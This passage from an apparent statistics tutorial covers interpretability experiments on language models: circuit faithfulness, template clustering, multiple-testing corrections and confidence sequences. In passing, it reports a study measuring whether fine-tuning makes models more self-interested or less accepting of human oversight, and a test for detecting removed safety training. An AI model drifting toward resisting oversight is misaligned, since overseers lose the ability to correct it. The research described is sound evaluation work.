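Extreme scores came mostly from prompts on which the full model's output hardly changed, because the score divides the circuit's error by that change. If the full model's output changes by 0.01 in probability and the circuit's change differs from that by 0.2, the unfaithfulness is 20. The same error on a prompt with a change of 0.5 gives 0.4. Wu and colleagues found that the undivided error tended to be larger on prompts where the full model's output changed more, so the prompts with extreme scores were not the ones on which the circuit made its largest errors. This pattern generally held across three tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M,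 another small model, although many of the individual correlations were not significant.

Division explains only part of the variation. On prompts where the full model responds strongly, the most important edges contribute much more, while minor edges contribute only slightly more. Minor edges therefore account for a larger share of the total on prompts with a weak response, and a circuit of fixed size misses a larger proportion of the effect. The variation is thus "largely benign", as Wu and colleagues call it, but not entirely.

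They recommend the ratio of means for a whole set of prompts. Poor scores on prompts with little behaviour to explain have little effect on it, and it matches the way circuit discovery adds up edge scores over prompts. It suits a claim about the behaviour as a whole, but is less suited to a claim about prompts on which the model is nearly undecided, because it gives those prompts the least weight.

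Their explanation can't account for all of the variation between prompts. Miller and colleagues had earlier reported that the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the prompts, was up to 50 percentage points wide, and a handful of extreme values can't widen that range.

### Averages that hide two groups

A high CV can mean that the effect varies widely around one average, or that the prompts fall into two groups with different effects. Suppose a head raises the margin by 2 on 60% of pairs and lowers it by 2 on the other 40%. The average effect is 0.4, the standard deviation is 1.96 and the CV is 4.9. According to the formula, it takes 188 pairs to show that the average is not zero. Yet the effect is the same for every pair within a group, and no pair's margin rises by 0.4. If the groups were equal in size, the average would be zero and the head would appear to have no effect.

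Opposite effects occur in real models. Wu and colleagues took a circuit from the prompt "The senators like to watch television shows and", where it promotes plural verbs, and applied it to "The teachers the parent". On the second prompt, the full model also gives plural verbs a higher probability than singular ones, by 0.12, but the transferred circuit gave singular verbs the higher probability, by 0.22. They chose this one pair of prompts as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

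Word order alone may cause smaller differences. In the indirect object task, the correct name can come first ("Mary and John … John gave") or second ("John and Mary … John gave"). Miller and colleagues found that the circuit recovered systematically more of the margin when the correct name came second. An average over both orders therefore depends on how many prompts of each the researcher included.

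A circuit can have a good average score even when the prompts fall into groups that rely on different parts of the model. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition prompts with an equal number of prompts asking which object is in a named box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box task, where the score measures how much of the model's behaviour the circuit reproduces. The two tasks therefore rely on different parts of the model. But a single circuit found from the mixed prompts scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Someone who saw only those two scores could easily have concluded that one mechanism handles both tasks.

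The same problem can arise within one task. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Rai and colleagues therefore suggest grouping prompts before averaging. They describe each prompt by the scores of all its edges, use a clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar scores, and look for a circuit in each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses that still need testing on prompts not used to form them.

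For a single head, a plot is often enough. The simplest plot shows each pair's effect in logits as a dot, with separate columns or colours for name order, template and object. This makes it easy to see if the dots form two clusters or if a group falls below zero, which a bar with an error bar would hide.

If the paper reports normalised recovery, it is also useful to plot the change from the patch against the gap. If a patch always restores half of the gap, all the points lie on a line through the origin with slope 0.5. Two groups with different recoveries form two lines. In the five-pair example, the pair with a recovery of 9 appears near the origin, less than one logit above the line that the others follow, so readers are unlikely to mistake it for the most important result.

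A plot can't show a group that the sample missed. If 20% of the population behaves differently, eight random pairs have only a 20% chance of including at least three from that group, and one or two odd points are easy to dismiss as outliers. With 30 pairs, the chance is 96%.

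## Prompts that share a template

A researcher can make 200 prompts by changing the names, places and objects in four sentence frames. The formulas so far would treat these as 200 independent observations. But if one frame is easy for a model, the model will probably do well on all 50 prompts made from it, so the fiftieth adds little information to the first ten. The 200 prompts are therefore good evidence about those four frames, but weak evidence about the many other ways to word the same task.

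### Intra-template correlation and the design effect

Suppose each prompt's score differs from the overall average for two reasons. One part of the difference, with variance τ², is the same for every prompt from a template. The rest, with variance ω², is particular to the prompt. The intra-template correlation, ρ (rho), is the share of the total variance that lies between templates:

ρ = τ² / (τ² + ω²)

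ρ is also the correlation between the scores of two prompts from the same template. If ρ is 0, the template makes no difference. If ρ is 1, all prompts from a template get the same score, so one prompt per template is enough.

With k templates and m prompts from each, the variance of the average score is

τ²/k + ω²/(km)

Adding names to the same frames increases m, which shrinks only the second term. If σ² is the total variance, τ² + ω², the same expression can be written as

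(σ²/km) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The first factor is the variance that km independent prompts would give. The second, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For 4 templates of 50 prompts each and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 200 prompts give the same precision as 200 / 15.7, or about 13, independent prompts.

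| Templates | Prompts from each | Total | Design effect (ρ = 0.3) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 2.2 | 9 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 15.7 | 13 |
| 4 | 500 | 2,000 | 150.7 | 13 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 6.7 | 30 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 2.2 | 91 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 1 | 200 |

Forty templates of 5 prompts give seven times the effective sample size of four templates of 50, though both use 200 prompts. With four templates, going from 200 prompts to 2,000 adds almost nothing, because the effective sample size can never exceed k/ρ, where k is the number of templates and ρ is the correlation between prompts that share a template. Here ρ is 0.3, so the limit is 13.3.

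The same limit applies to the 100,000 indirect object examples that Wang and colleagues generated from 15 templates. The interval of 99.25% to 99.35% is right for prompts from that generator, but as a sample of indirect object sentences in general, the examples are equivalent to at most 50 independent prompts if ρ is 0.3, and at most 1,500 if ρ is 0.01.

Prompts can also share something other than the frame, such as the object they mention. In the experiment where GPT-2 small failed on nearly all the prompts about keys but few of the others, the object explains more than half of the variance in the results. If the other seven objects are about equally hard, the correlation ρ between results on prompts with the same object is roughly 0.6. The experiment's 300 prompts then give about as much information about objects in general as 14 independent prompts would.

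Occasionally ρ is negative, and grouping makes the average more precise. The notebook has eight margins, two for each of four sentences. The model's bias toward certain names pushes the two margins for each sentence in opposite directions, so ρ is about −0.8. Treating the margins as independent gave a standard error of 0.48, but calculating it from the four sentence averages gives 0.22.

### The clustered standard error

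A researcher doesn't need to know ρ in advance, because the standard error can be calculated directly from grouped data. Miller gives the formula for benchmark questions that come in groups:

clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the overall average, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different prompts from the same template. If prompts from one template tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

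There is a shortcut that gives practically the same number. Add up the deviations from the overall average within each template, square each template's total, add the squares, take the square root and divide by n. Suppose a model gets 50, 49, 36 and 25 right answers on four templates of 50 prompts, which is 80% overall. An average template would have 40 right answers, so the totals are 10, 9, −4 and −15, and the clustered standard error is

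√(100 + 81 + 16 + 225) / 200 = 0.103

That is 10.3 percentage points, compared with 2.8 from the ordinary formula. (In this example ρ is about 0.31.)

Miller also calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has each mathematics problem in ten languages. Squaring the ratio of the two standard errors gives the design effect, from which we can roughly estimate ρ by treating the groups as equal in size.

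| Benchmark | Questions per group | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Rough ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 16.4 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 10 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3.3 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

DROP's 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. The questions in each group share a passage or a problem rather than a sentence frame, so we can't use the table to predict ρ in a patching experiment. But the table does show that assuming ρ = 0.3 is not extreme.

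When comparing two conditions, the researcher should apply the same formula to the differences in score. The differences may have a much lower ρ than the scores, because the difficulty of a template that is hard in both conditions cancels in the subtraction. But if a head matters in only some templates, the differences will also cluster by template.

### When there are only a few templates

The clustered formula also fails when there are few templates. With one template, the deviations always add up to zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero whatever the data. With four, it tends to underestimate the variation between templates, and the usual multiplier of 1.96 is too small. If the templates are of equal size and their averages follow a normal distribution, a nominal 95% interval covers the true average about 81% of the time with 4 templates, 90% with 10 and 94% with 40.

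Bowyer and colleagues tested this for right-or-wrong answers. They gave each simulated model an overall accuracy and let its accuracy vary from group to group. In small datasets, both the ordinary and the clustered interval too often failed to contain the true accuracy. The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, which work well for independent prompts, ignore the grouping and also had the wrong coverage. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at all the sizes they tried. The test was demanding because the simulation settings imply a ρ above 0.59 in half of the cases, higher than on any of Miller's three benchmarks.

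The simplest remedy is to calculate one average per template and treat those averages as the data, with a multiplier from the t-distribution. In the example above, the four averages are 100%, 98%, 72% and 50%. Their standard error is 11.9 points and the multiplier for four values is 3.18, so the interval is 80% ± 38 points. The interval extends above 100%, which is impossible, but its width correctly reflects how little can be inferred about a fifth template from four. For a comparison, the sign test then needs at least six templates instead of six pairs.

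Bowyer and colleagues used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the overall accuracy and the spread between groups together. It assumes that the groups' accuracies follow a beta distribution around the overall accuracy. The computer draws many combinations of overall accuracy and spread from the prior and weights each by how well it predicts the number of right answers in every group. It then computes the interval from the weighted draws, which keeps the limits between 0% and 100%. With four templates, however, the result depends noticeably on the prior for the spread.

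With a few dozen templates, a bootstrap that resamples whole templates is a good option. It works for any score, including a ratio of means, because each resample keeps the prompts from a template together. It isn't reliable with four templates, because resampling them can produce only 35 different combinations.

### Paraphrases as repeated measures

Prompts can also share their content but differ in wording. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested whether further training on harmful advice makes a model more self-interested or less willing to accept human oversight. Kaplan used 30 questions per trait, each in six paraphrases, for a total of 180 prompts per trait. Kaplan treated the paraphrases as repeated measurements of one question and resampled whole questions 10,000 times to compute confidence intervals.

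As a check, Kaplan ran each version of the models twice and compared the two sets of answers, so the true difference was zero. The 95% intervals excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons for self-interest and 1 of 40 for oversight, close to the expected 5%.

The number of questions limited how small a change the experiment could detect. In a model that gave the desired answer to about 95% of the self-interest prompts, 30 questions were enough to detect a change of about 3 points. In models that did so less often (63% to 85%), the smallest detectable change was between 6.5 and 11 points, and Kaplan estimates that detecting a 5-point change would take 50 to 140 questions.

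Paraphrases are still useful, because averaging over them reduces the influence of any one wording. In Kaplan's experiment the models sampled their answers at random, so averaging six answers per question also reduced the noise from sampling. If a researcher uses the same six wordings for every question, the prompts are grouped in two ways, by question and by wording. Adding questions then makes the result more precise for those six wordings, but the researcher still can't tell whether it holds for other wordings.

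### Different templates, different circuits

A low score on one template could just mean that the same mechanism works less well there. Wu and colleagues looked for differences in the mechanism itself. They computed a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts for a task, spread over many templates. They scored every edge by its contribution to the output as the input changes in small steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and kept the edges with the largest scores. They then measured the overlap between each pair of circuits with the Jaccard index (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit).

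They did this for GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on three tasks: subject-verb agreement, indirect object identification and Greater-Than. In all six cases the circuits depended on the template. This dependence was clearest for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups.

The circuit from the prompt about senators, which reversed the model's preference when applied to the prompt about teachers, shared only about 164 edges with the circuit from the teachers prompt. The two circuits had 712 and 754 edges, and their Jaccard index was 0.126. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 16 edges.

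Wu and colleagues also tested small models trained on Python code on two tasks, choosing the right closing quotation mark and choosing between "else" and "elif". The average overlap between circuits from different templates ranged from 0.21 to 0.45, depending on the model and task. Two circuits of equal size with that much overlap share between 35% and 62% of their edges, so how different the circuits are is a matter of degree. Some of these models had been trained to keep most of their weights at zero, which might have forced them to use one circuit for all templates. Overlap increased as the number of non-zero weights fell, but on the quotation mark task the overlap between unrelated tasks rose by a similar amount, so the models may have been reusing the same few parts for everything.

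Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because nobody can list all the task's templates. An intervention that works on the tested templates could then fail on a new one. They suggest defining a task by the model's behaviour instead, as the set of prompts that use the same circuit, but acknowledge that there is no principled way to find that set yet.

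Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, are more optimistic about describing circuits for groups of similar prompts. They used 30 indirect object templates (15 wordings, each in both name orders) and traced a circuit for each prompt that the model answered correctly. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear clusters, one for each name order, and wording made little difference. Two representative circuits could therefore describe this model's behaviour on all 30 templates. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed more clusters, which followed the wording.

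The two clusters in GPT-2 small still share some parts. Head 9 of layer 9 copies the right name in both, but it receives different information from earlier heads. When the right name comes second, those heads mark it as the second item in a pair. When it comes first, they rely on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. A claim that the head copies names may therefore hold for both orders even if an explanation of how it finds the name holds for only one.

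Whether prompts share a circuit also depends on the size of the model parts that make up the circuit. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found circuits for 1,000 prompts from each of six tasks in five models. They measured the share of each prompt's circuit that appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task. The median was 88.6% when the parts were attention heads and whole MLP blocks (the layers of neurons between the attention layers), but only 3.9% when they were single neurons. The high overlap in heads and blocks doesn't show that they are specific to the task, since disabling another task's heads and blocks reduced accuracy almost as much as disabling the task's own.

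### Does low overlap mean a different mechanism?

Two circuits can share few edges and still do the same thing, because a model often has several routes for the same information. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues demonstrated this on a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). The model receives a sequence of random words, followed by the start of the same sequence, and has to continue it. They kept the task fixed but made some prompts from rare words and others from common ones, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

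The circuits for rare and common words had different edges but worked about equally well on each other's prompts. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most word-frequency groups alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The test could reliably detect an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, for a circuit on its own type of prompt, but there was no reliable evidence of one. The test did detect differences in small models trained to use two separate mechanisms. Even with the template unchanged, circuits also varied between repeated extractions with the same kind of words.

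This weakens the argument from overlap alone, but Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the sentence frame. In a more relevant test, Rai and colleagues wrote variants of each of four tasks, and the variants differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 prompts from another variant. Of 136 pairs of variants, the circuits worked in both directions in 43, in only one direction in 86 and in neither in 7.

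| Task | Both directions | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Finding the object in a named box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain, so some failures may be small. A one-way transfer can also mean that one circuit contains most of the other. The results still support Wu and colleagues for indirect objects, but not for repeated sequences, where one circuit worked for all the variants tested. The Jaccard index did not predict well which circuits would transfer. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways.

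### Claims about a template and claims about a task

The number of prompts needed depends on whether a claim covers only the templates tested or a larger set that they sample. In the example with 50, 49, 36 and 25 right answers, the accuracy is 80%. Its standard error is 2.4 points if the claim is only about the average over those four templates, because the researcher can then ignore the variation between them, but 11.9 points if the claim is about the task in any wording.

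According to an earlier calculation, 96 independent prompts are enough to estimate an accuracy to within 10 points, or an average patching effect with a CV of 1 to within 20%. The table gives the samples needed for the same precision when prompts share a template.

| Claim about | What has to vary | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| One template | Names, places and objects | 96 prompts from that template |
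| The average over four named templates | Names, places and objects | At most 24 prompts from each |
| The task in any wording | The templates as well | 36 templates of 10 prompts, if ρ = 0.3 |

For the last claim, ten prompts per template would require 19 templates if ρ is 0.1 and 53 if it is 0.5. With ρ = 0.3, no number of prompts per template can bring the requirement below 29 templates. (The best number per template also depends on what a new template costs.)

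These numbers assume the templates are a random sample of ways to word the task, which is rarely true. Of the seven templates Wu and colleagues used for indirect object prompts, five begin with "Then,". Templates that resemble one another make the estimate of ρ too low and the result look more general than it is. Having several people write templates independently helps, as does deliberately varying the sentence structure.

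A claim that a mechanism works throughout a task also needs a test on templates that weren't used to find it. The earlier replication on two connected heads in GPT-2 small succeeded in all eight of its templates. If those eight were a random sample, the result would still be consistent with failure in up to 31% of templates, by the formula used for eight prompts without a mistake. Showing that a mechanism works in more than 90% of templates would take 29 new templates without a failure, each with enough prompts to tell success from failure.

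## Testing many components and stopping early

A researcher who patches each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and tests whether each average effect differs from zero has run 144 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 7 heads (144 × 0.05) would appear significant even if none had any effect. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴⁴, or 99.9%. If a paper presents only the seven "significant" heads and doesn't mention the other 137, readers can't see that all seven could be false positives.

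Neuroscientists made this point in 2009 by putting a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, an early language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers, which erased everything it had learned. The test used 300 sentences from film reviews. For each principal component (a direction in which the activations vary strongly) in each layer, it measured the correlation between the model's activations and whether the review was positive. Some of the correlations had p < 0.05.

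### Two corrections

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 144 heads, the threshold becomes 0.05/144 = 0.00035, which keeps the chance of any false positives at 5% or less, whether or not the tests are independent. A sign test needs at least 13 pairs to meet this threshold, even if all the effects go in the same direction, since 12 pairs give p = 0.0005 and 13 give p = 0.0002. With eight pairs, if none of the 144 heads had an effect, about one would still show the same sign on all eight by chance.

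The correction costs fewer extra prompts than its strict threshold suggests. In the power formula, 1.96 becomes 3.58, so that

n = (3.58 + 0.84)² × CV² ≈ 19.5 × CV²

This is 2.5 times as many pairs as for a single head. The head in the earlier example, which raises the margin by 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1.4, would need about 153 pairs instead of 62. Scanning all 32,491 edges would raise the number only to about 250.

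The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th one with k × 0.05/144, finds the largest k that passes, and keeps the first k heads. Suppose the six smallest p-values are these, and none of the remaining 138 is below its own threshold:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
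| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00035 | 0.00035 |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.00035 | 0.00069 |
| 3 | 0.0009 | 0.00035 | 0.00104 |
| 4 | 0.0013 | 0.00035 | 0.00139 |
| 5 | 0.0016 | 0.00035 | 0.00174 |
| 6 | 0.0060 | 0.00035 | 0.00208 |

Bonferroni keeps two heads and Benjamini-Hochberg keeps five. Benjamini-Hochberg limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the heads it keeps. This rate is an average over repeated experiments, so the actual share among these five heads could be higher than the limit. The limit is also guaranteed only if the tests are independent or positively related.

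*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) recommends controlling the false discovery rate for exploratory work, where some false leads are acceptable. This suits a first scan whose candidates will be tested again. If a paper's argument depends on one specific head, Bonferroni is the better choice. Neither correction makes up for a very small sample. With eight pairs and a sign test, at least 23 heads would need to score eight out of eight before any of them counted as significant under Benjamini-Hochberg.

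Both corrections guard only against results that arise by chance. A simple classifier trained on the random BERT's activations predicted the reviews' sentiment with above-chance accuracy, probably because even random weights preserve some information about which words a sentence contains. More data would make such a result more statistically significant but would not show what a trained model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights and checking whether the effect is larger in the trained network.

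### Why the top head looks stronger than it is

Each head's estimated effect is its true effect plus a random error. Ranking the heads favours those with large positive errors, so the top head's true effect is usually smaller than its estimate. Suppose none of the 144 heads has any effect on average, their estimates are independent, and effects on individual pairs have a standard deviation of 1.4. The highest estimate is then about 2.6 standard errors above zero on average. The top head would appear to raise the margin by 1.3 with eight pairs and by 0.67 with 30. Even the smaller figure is more than the true effect of the head in the earlier example.

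This bias also affects heads that do matter if several have similar effects, because the one that ranks first is then often the one whose effect was overestimated by chance in that sample. A head whose effect is far larger than all the others would rank first on almost any sample, so its estimate is hardly biased.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured this "winner's curse" in rankings of language models, where the statistics are the same. They randomly split the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks in half 200 times, picked the top model on one half and scored it again on the other. The winner's score was off by 2.38 percentage points on average. The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so it would be about 1.7 points on the full benchmarks.

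They also propose a correction that uses the same data. It draws many resamples with fewer tasks than the original (268 instead of 500, for example) and records how far each resample's winner scores above its own score on all the tasks. The average excess, multiplied by √(268/500) to allow for the smaller samples, is the estimated bias. In the split-half test, the correction reduced the error from 2.38 to 0.73 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks with 173 entries, it lowered the scores of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. This 0.9-point reduction is larger than the improvement in 7 of the 13 records set on that benchmark in 2025.

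The same method could correct the estimate for the top-ranked head in a scan, treating heads as models and prompt pairs as tasks. But its theory assumes many tasks, so it doesn't solve the problem for a scan on ten pairs.

### Measuring on fresh prompts

The prompts used to rank a head first can't also give an unbiased estimate of its effect, because their random errors helped to select it. An average or confidence interval computed from the same prompts includes those errors. Errors on fresh prompts are independent of the selection, so the ordinary formulas work.

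Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, kept the two steps apart in a study of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 784 attention heads. The task was to copy a value from earlier in the prompt:

1. Erramilli ranked all 784 heads by how much attention they paid to the right value compared with the two wrong ones.
2. On a separate set of prompts, Erramilli disabled each of the top 32 heads in turn and measured the effect on the margin.
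3. From these, Erramilli chose eight heads, at most two per layer, by the lower ends of their confidence intervals.
4. On 256 further prompts, Erramilli compared the eight with control heads from the same layers.

The selected heads lowered the margin much more than the controls did, and the interval for the difference excluded zero. Erramilli matched the controls to the selected heads on attention and output size, without looking at their effects, so the choice of controls did not favour the selected heads. The result covers only prompts on which the model already clearly preferred the right value.

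Retesting only the candidates on fresh prompts also reduces the number of tests that need correction. If a scan of 144 heads yields five candidates, the threshold in the second experiment is 0.05/5 = 0.01, which a sign test can reach with eight pairs instead of 13. If the claim is about the whole task, the fresh prompts need new templates.

An effect can shrink considerably in this kind of second test. In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) used layers of the language model Gemma 4 31B to control a simulated robot and disabled one head that had stood out in earlier tests. The robot's success rate fell by 53.3 percentage points, compared with 16.7 for a control head in the same layer, a ratio of 3.2. The ratio averaged 1.82 over five training runs including this one, so the other four averaged about 1.5, roughly half the first result. Disabling the chosen head did more damage than disabling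 the control head in all five runs.

Bektursun also shows how to account for choices that a list of tests leaves out. In a group of 192 heads, four that mattered for simple non-language tasks were all among the 38 that scored highest for copying words in English text. If the scores were unrelated to the heads' importance for the tasks, this would happen with probability 0.0013. But a researcher could have tried a different score or cutoff. Bektursun therefore shuffled the scores among the heads 10,000 times and each time took the best result over three scores and three cutoffs. Accounting for this search raised the p-value to 0.013. Even that may be too low, because the calculation left out a fifth head that met the same criterion for the tasks but was not among the 38.

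### A direction, a layer and a score from the same 16 pairs

Selection bias can arise in choosing a layer as well as in choosing heads. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) presents a test that uses a model's activations to tell whether someone has removed its safety training. For each of three concepts, the test uses 16 pairs of prompts, such as "How do I build an explosive device at home?" and the same question about a birdhouse. It finds the direction in activation space from the average for harmless prompts to the average for harmful ones, and measures how many standard deviations separate the two groups along it. It repeats this in the middle layers and keeps the layer with the largest separation. A separation above 3.5 standard deviations counts as a pass, and one below 2.0 as critical.

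The same 16 pairs thus determine the direction, the layer and the score. Even random activations would show some separation, because the direction is defined to run from one sample average to the other. Choosing the best layer increases the separation further.

Messenger calculated bootstrap intervals for 42 scores, one for each of three concepts in 14 models. The median width of the 95% intervals was 3.36, more than twice the distance between the two thresholds. Of the 42 intervals, 26 included 3.5, so it was uncertain whether the model passed. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the score for harmful content was 8.37, which was above its interval of 3.64 to 7.95.

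Messenger takes this as evidence that the scores are too high and recommends reporting the lower end of the interval instead. Four of the six instruction-tuned models that pass on harmful content would then fail. But reporting the lower end would raise the scores of two models without safety training, which scored 0.69 and 0.48 but had intervals starting at 0.76 and 0.52. A likely reason is that a resample of 16 pairs contains only about 10 different ones. A direction fitted to fewer pairs can separate them more easily by chance, which makes the resampled scores too high as well.

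The bootstrap cannot correct for choosing the direction and layer on the same data used to measure the separation, because every resample repeats that problem. A better method would choose the direction and layer on some of the pairs and measure the separation on the others. With 16 pairs, each step has few to work with, but the researcher can rotate the roles so that every pair is used once for measurement.

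### Heads in the same layer are not independent

Some analyses use the heads themselves as data points, for example to test whether heads with a certain function have larger weights than other heads. A model with 1,024 heads provides fewer than 1,024 independent observations, because heads in the same layer receive the same input and often resemble one another, as prompts from one template do.

Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, tested whether retrieval heads, which copy information from far back in a long text, have larger query weights (the weights that determine what a head looks for) than other heads. In LLaMA-2-7B, 42 of the 1,024 heads were retrieval heads, and their query weights were larger by 0.47 standard deviations. A t-test that treated all the heads as independent gave p = 0.000007.

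Bayram then used a layer-clustered permutation test. It shuffles the labels "retrieval" and "other" among the heads within each layer, recalculates the difference in weights, and repeats this 10,000 times. Every layer keeps its number of retrieval heads, so if these heads are common in layers where all heads have large weights, the shuffled data show the same pattern. The p-value rose to 0.43. (An equal-variance t-test on a difference of that size would give about 0.003 instead of 0.000007, but this is still very far from 0.43.)

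The difference remained significant in two of the other three models, with p-values of 0.0003 and 0.0001, and both results passed a Benjamini-Hochberg correction for the four models. But the effects had opposite signs, as retrieval heads had smaller weights in Qwen2.5-7B and larger ones in OLMo-2-7B.

The fourth result, for LLaMA-3.1-8B, looks odd because the p-value was 0.9998, meaning that almost every shuffle gave a difference at least as large as the real one. This can happen if differences between layers shift all the shuffled values away from zero and the test counts only the values beyond the real one. The retrieval heads would then have unusually small weights for their layers, so the high p-value would not mean "no effect". A correlation of −0.15 after removing layer averages is consistent with this explanation. To avoid this problem, a permutation test should measure how far the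 real difference lies from the centre of the shuffled ones, in either direction.

Bektursun shuffled the scores 10,000 times, moving them freely between layers. Three of the four heads were in layer 27, so if heads in that layer generally copy words more than heads elsewhere, the true p-value is higher than 0.013.

When each head has its own test on many prompt pairs, similarity between heads matters less. Bonferroni is still valid, but it can be stricter than necessary. A sign-flip test can account for the similarity. For each prompt pair, the researcher randomly flips the signs of all 144 effects or leaves them all unchanged. The researcher then averages each head's effects across the pairs and records the largest average, ignoring its sign. After thousands of repetitions, the 95th percentile of these maxima is a threshold that only 5% of scans would exceed by chance. This assumes that,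 for a head without an effect, positive and negative values of the same size are equally likely.

### Checking the results along the way

Testing one head repeatedly as the data come in also creates extra chances for a false positive. Suppose a researcher runs 20 prompts, checks whether p is below 0.05, and if not runs 20 more, up to 200. An unlucky result leads to more data, while a lucky one ends the experiment. For a head with no effect and normally distributed results, the chance of finding "significance" at some point depends on the number of checks:

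| Equally spaced checks | False positives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

With no limit on the number of checks, the chance of a false positive approaches 100%. If the researcher scans 144 heads this way, with up to ten checks each, about 28 heads with no effect will pass instead of seven. Stopping early also exaggerates real effects, because the experiment tends to end when the estimate is at a high point.

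One remedy is to decide on the number of checks beforehand and use a stricter threshold at each. For ten checks, a threshold of about 0.0106 keeps the total risk of a false positive at 5%, but only if the researcher keeps to the plan.

### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, allows any number of checks without a plan. It replaces the confidence interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, one after each prompt, such that

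P(θ lies in Cₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − δ

Here θ is the true average score and δ is the accepted risk of error, which is 0.05 for a 95% sequence. An ordinary method gives each interval separately a 95% chance of containing θ, while a confidence sequence gives a 95% chance that all the intervals contain it. With a confidence sequence, the researcher can therefore check the results after every prompt and stop for any reason.

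Asiaee offers two versions, both for scores between 0 and 1. The simpler one starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which for a fixed number of prompts gives the interval

average ± √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

With 100 prompts this is ± 0.136. To cover every possible n, the method divides δ among them:

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

These shares add up to δ because the sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6. Using δₙ instead of δ widens the interval to ± 0.26 with 100 prompts, and from ± 0.030 to ± 0.070 with 2,000 prompts. This is a Bonferroni correction over checks instead of heads, with most of the risk assigned to the early checks.

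Hoeffding's interval depends only on n. It is just as wide when every score is 0.97 as when half are 0 and half are 1. The second version adapts to the scores by means of an imaginary gambler, who tries to disprove that the true average is some value m. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and chooses a bet λ before each prompt. After n prompts with scores B₁ to Bₙ, the capital is

Kₙ(m) = (1 + λ₁(B₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Bₙ − m))

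If m is the true average, every bet is fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. For δ = 0.05, the method therefore rules out m once the capital reaches 20. The confidence sequence consists of the values of m that the method has not ruled out. The bets depend on earlier scores, so if the scores are consistently above m, the bets grow and the capital rises quickly.

### How to read the GPT-2 results

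Asiaee applied both versions to circuits for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Each experiment restored a set of heads and measured normalised recovery, with values limited to between 0 and 1. "Certified" means the lower end of the 95% confidence sequence had reached the stated recovery.

| Heads | Average recovery | Prompts for 0.90, betting | Prompts for 0.90, Hoeffding | Prompts for 0.95, betting |
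|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | over 2,000 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | over 2,000 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 1,973 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 1,954 | 369 |
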